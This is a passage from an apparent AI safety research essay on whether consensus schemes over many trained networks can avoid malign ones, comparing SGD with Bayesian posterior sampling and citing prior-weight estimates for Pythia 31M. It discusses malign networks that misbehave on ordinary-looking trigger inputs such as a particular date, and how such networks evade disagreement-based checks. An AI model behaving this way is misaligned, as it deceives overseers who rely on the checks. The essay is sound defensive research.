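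On those 17 problems, no model in a very large and varied set was right, so the assumption that the set always contains the truth failed. This is the most direct evidence here on realizability, though the failures needn't have been dangerous. If the models gave different wrong answers, a consensus scheme would ask for help because they disagreed. The 5.2% is therefore an upper limit on how often all 67 would have agreed on a wrong answer. The result also doesn't show whether any model was malign, and a wrong answer in mathematics is usually benign.

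A consensus scheme depends most on disagreement in situations unlike the training data, where the data do little to constrain the networks' answers. The networks may disagree, which would prompt the scheme to ask a question, but they may also share a tendency from their common architecture and training, in which case it would not ask. Kosoy suggested measuring confidence with a neural network Gaussian process, which describes how an infinitely wide network with random parameters would predict after Bayesian updating. Its uncertainty generally grows for inputs far from the data. But even perfect detection of unfamiliar inputs would only improve calibration and would not prevent malign behavior, because a malign network can misbehave on an input that looks ordinary, such as a routine message on a particular date.

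### How closely training resembles Bayesian sampling

Hubinger's comparison with MAP may be too pessimistic about how training selects a network. If training picks a network at random in proportion to posterior weight, a malign hypothesis with more weight is selected more often, but not always. After ten green days in the lights example, a MAP learner always selects Switcher, while a learner that draws one hypothesis at random selects Steady 40% of the time. Ten independent draws include Steady at least once with a probability of 99.4%.

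The 10% chance of a safe run in the earlier table then corresponds to malign networks having nine times the weight of safe ones. If they had 1,000 times the weight, designers would need about 4,600 runs for a 99% chance of at least one safe network. At a ratio of 2¹⁰⁰, they would need about 6 × 10³⁰. Perfect sampling would make the runs independent, but most of them would still share a mistake if networks that make it had most of the weight.

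In 2021, Mingard and colleagues presented evidence that SGD is approximately a Bayesian sampler whose prior is the distribution of functions that a network computes when its parameters are random. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, think the strict version of this idea is probably false for real networks. Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, a noisy variant of SGD, samples from the posterior in principle but would take unrealistically long to do so, and ordinary SGD also departs from the posterior on small scales. They find a weaker version reasonable, in which training ends up in each broad region of good solutions about as often as the region's prior weight implies.

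They also estimated the prior weight of an actual language model, Pythia 31M, which has 31 million parameters. This weight is the probability that random parameters would produce a network with nearly the same predictions, and they put it at about one in 10 to the power of 360 million, or 2 to the power of minus 1.2 billion. Their method can greatly underestimate this probability but is unlikely to overestimate it by much.

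If the true hypothesis had a prior weight like this, Theorem 2 would require an even smaller alpha, and the top set could contain more networks than anyone could run. Training data can raise the true hypothesis's weight enormously, as demonstrations do for the model of a human, but it can't change the relative weights of malign and benign networks that fit the data equally well.

This work comes closest to the question of strong realizability because it measures prior weight. It also found that overfit networks, which do well on their training data but badly on new data, occupy less of the parameter space than networks that generalize well. This is mildly encouraging because it suggests that arbitrary exceptions reduce a network's prior weight. However, Scherlis and Belrose count networks as similar if they make nearly the same predictions on a chosen dataset. A malign network that matches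 a benign one on all of that dataset can fall within the same volume, so the estimate can't be used to tell which of the two has more prior weight.

Experiments that compare SGD directly with a posterior have used small problems. *Almost Bayesian* (2025) trained many identical networks to separate two crescent-shaped groups of points and sorted the results into clusters of similar solutions. SGD favored one cluster more than an approximate posterior did. The two distributions agreed almost entirely after tempering, but the amount of tempering was chosen to give a good fit. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) gives a theoretical reason for caution. Training with noise settles into the posterior if it runs long enough, even when the noise is very small, but training without noise can get stuck elsewhere. Both papers concern calibration, meaning whether SGD yields the right probabilities,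 and neither compares benign with malign solutions.

Other researchers try to sample the posterior directly instead of relying on SGD to do it. *Humble your Overconfident Networks* (2025) moves a population of networks through parameter space. For larger models, this was slow to reach the probable regions, so the population started from networks that SGD had already trained. The paper also tempers the posterior to keep the population diverse, so the method no longer samples from the true posterior. The method may well improve calibration, but it would probably still miss a benign hypothesis far from every solution that SGD finds.

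*From Global to Local* (2025) proposes exploring only the neighborhood of one trained network, because samplers are not guaranteed to cover the whole posterior of a large network. In its tests on deep linear networks, a simplified type for which the correct answer is known, samplers recovered useful information about the local shape of the posterior.

Local sampling is of little use for finding a top set if the benign alternatives are far away. If Cohen is right that very different hypotheses lie close together, local sampling could be a first step toward extracting them. The tests measured the geometry around a solution, not whether neighboring networks behave differently on new inputs, so they don't settle his conjecture.

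LawZero's Scientist AI would avoid sampling networks by training one network to output posterior probabilities for statements, which could include statements about explanations. Even if that worked perfectly, the output would be an average over hypotheses. The harm bound of Bengio and colleagues requires the highest risk that any plausible hypothesis predicts, which an average doesn't provide.
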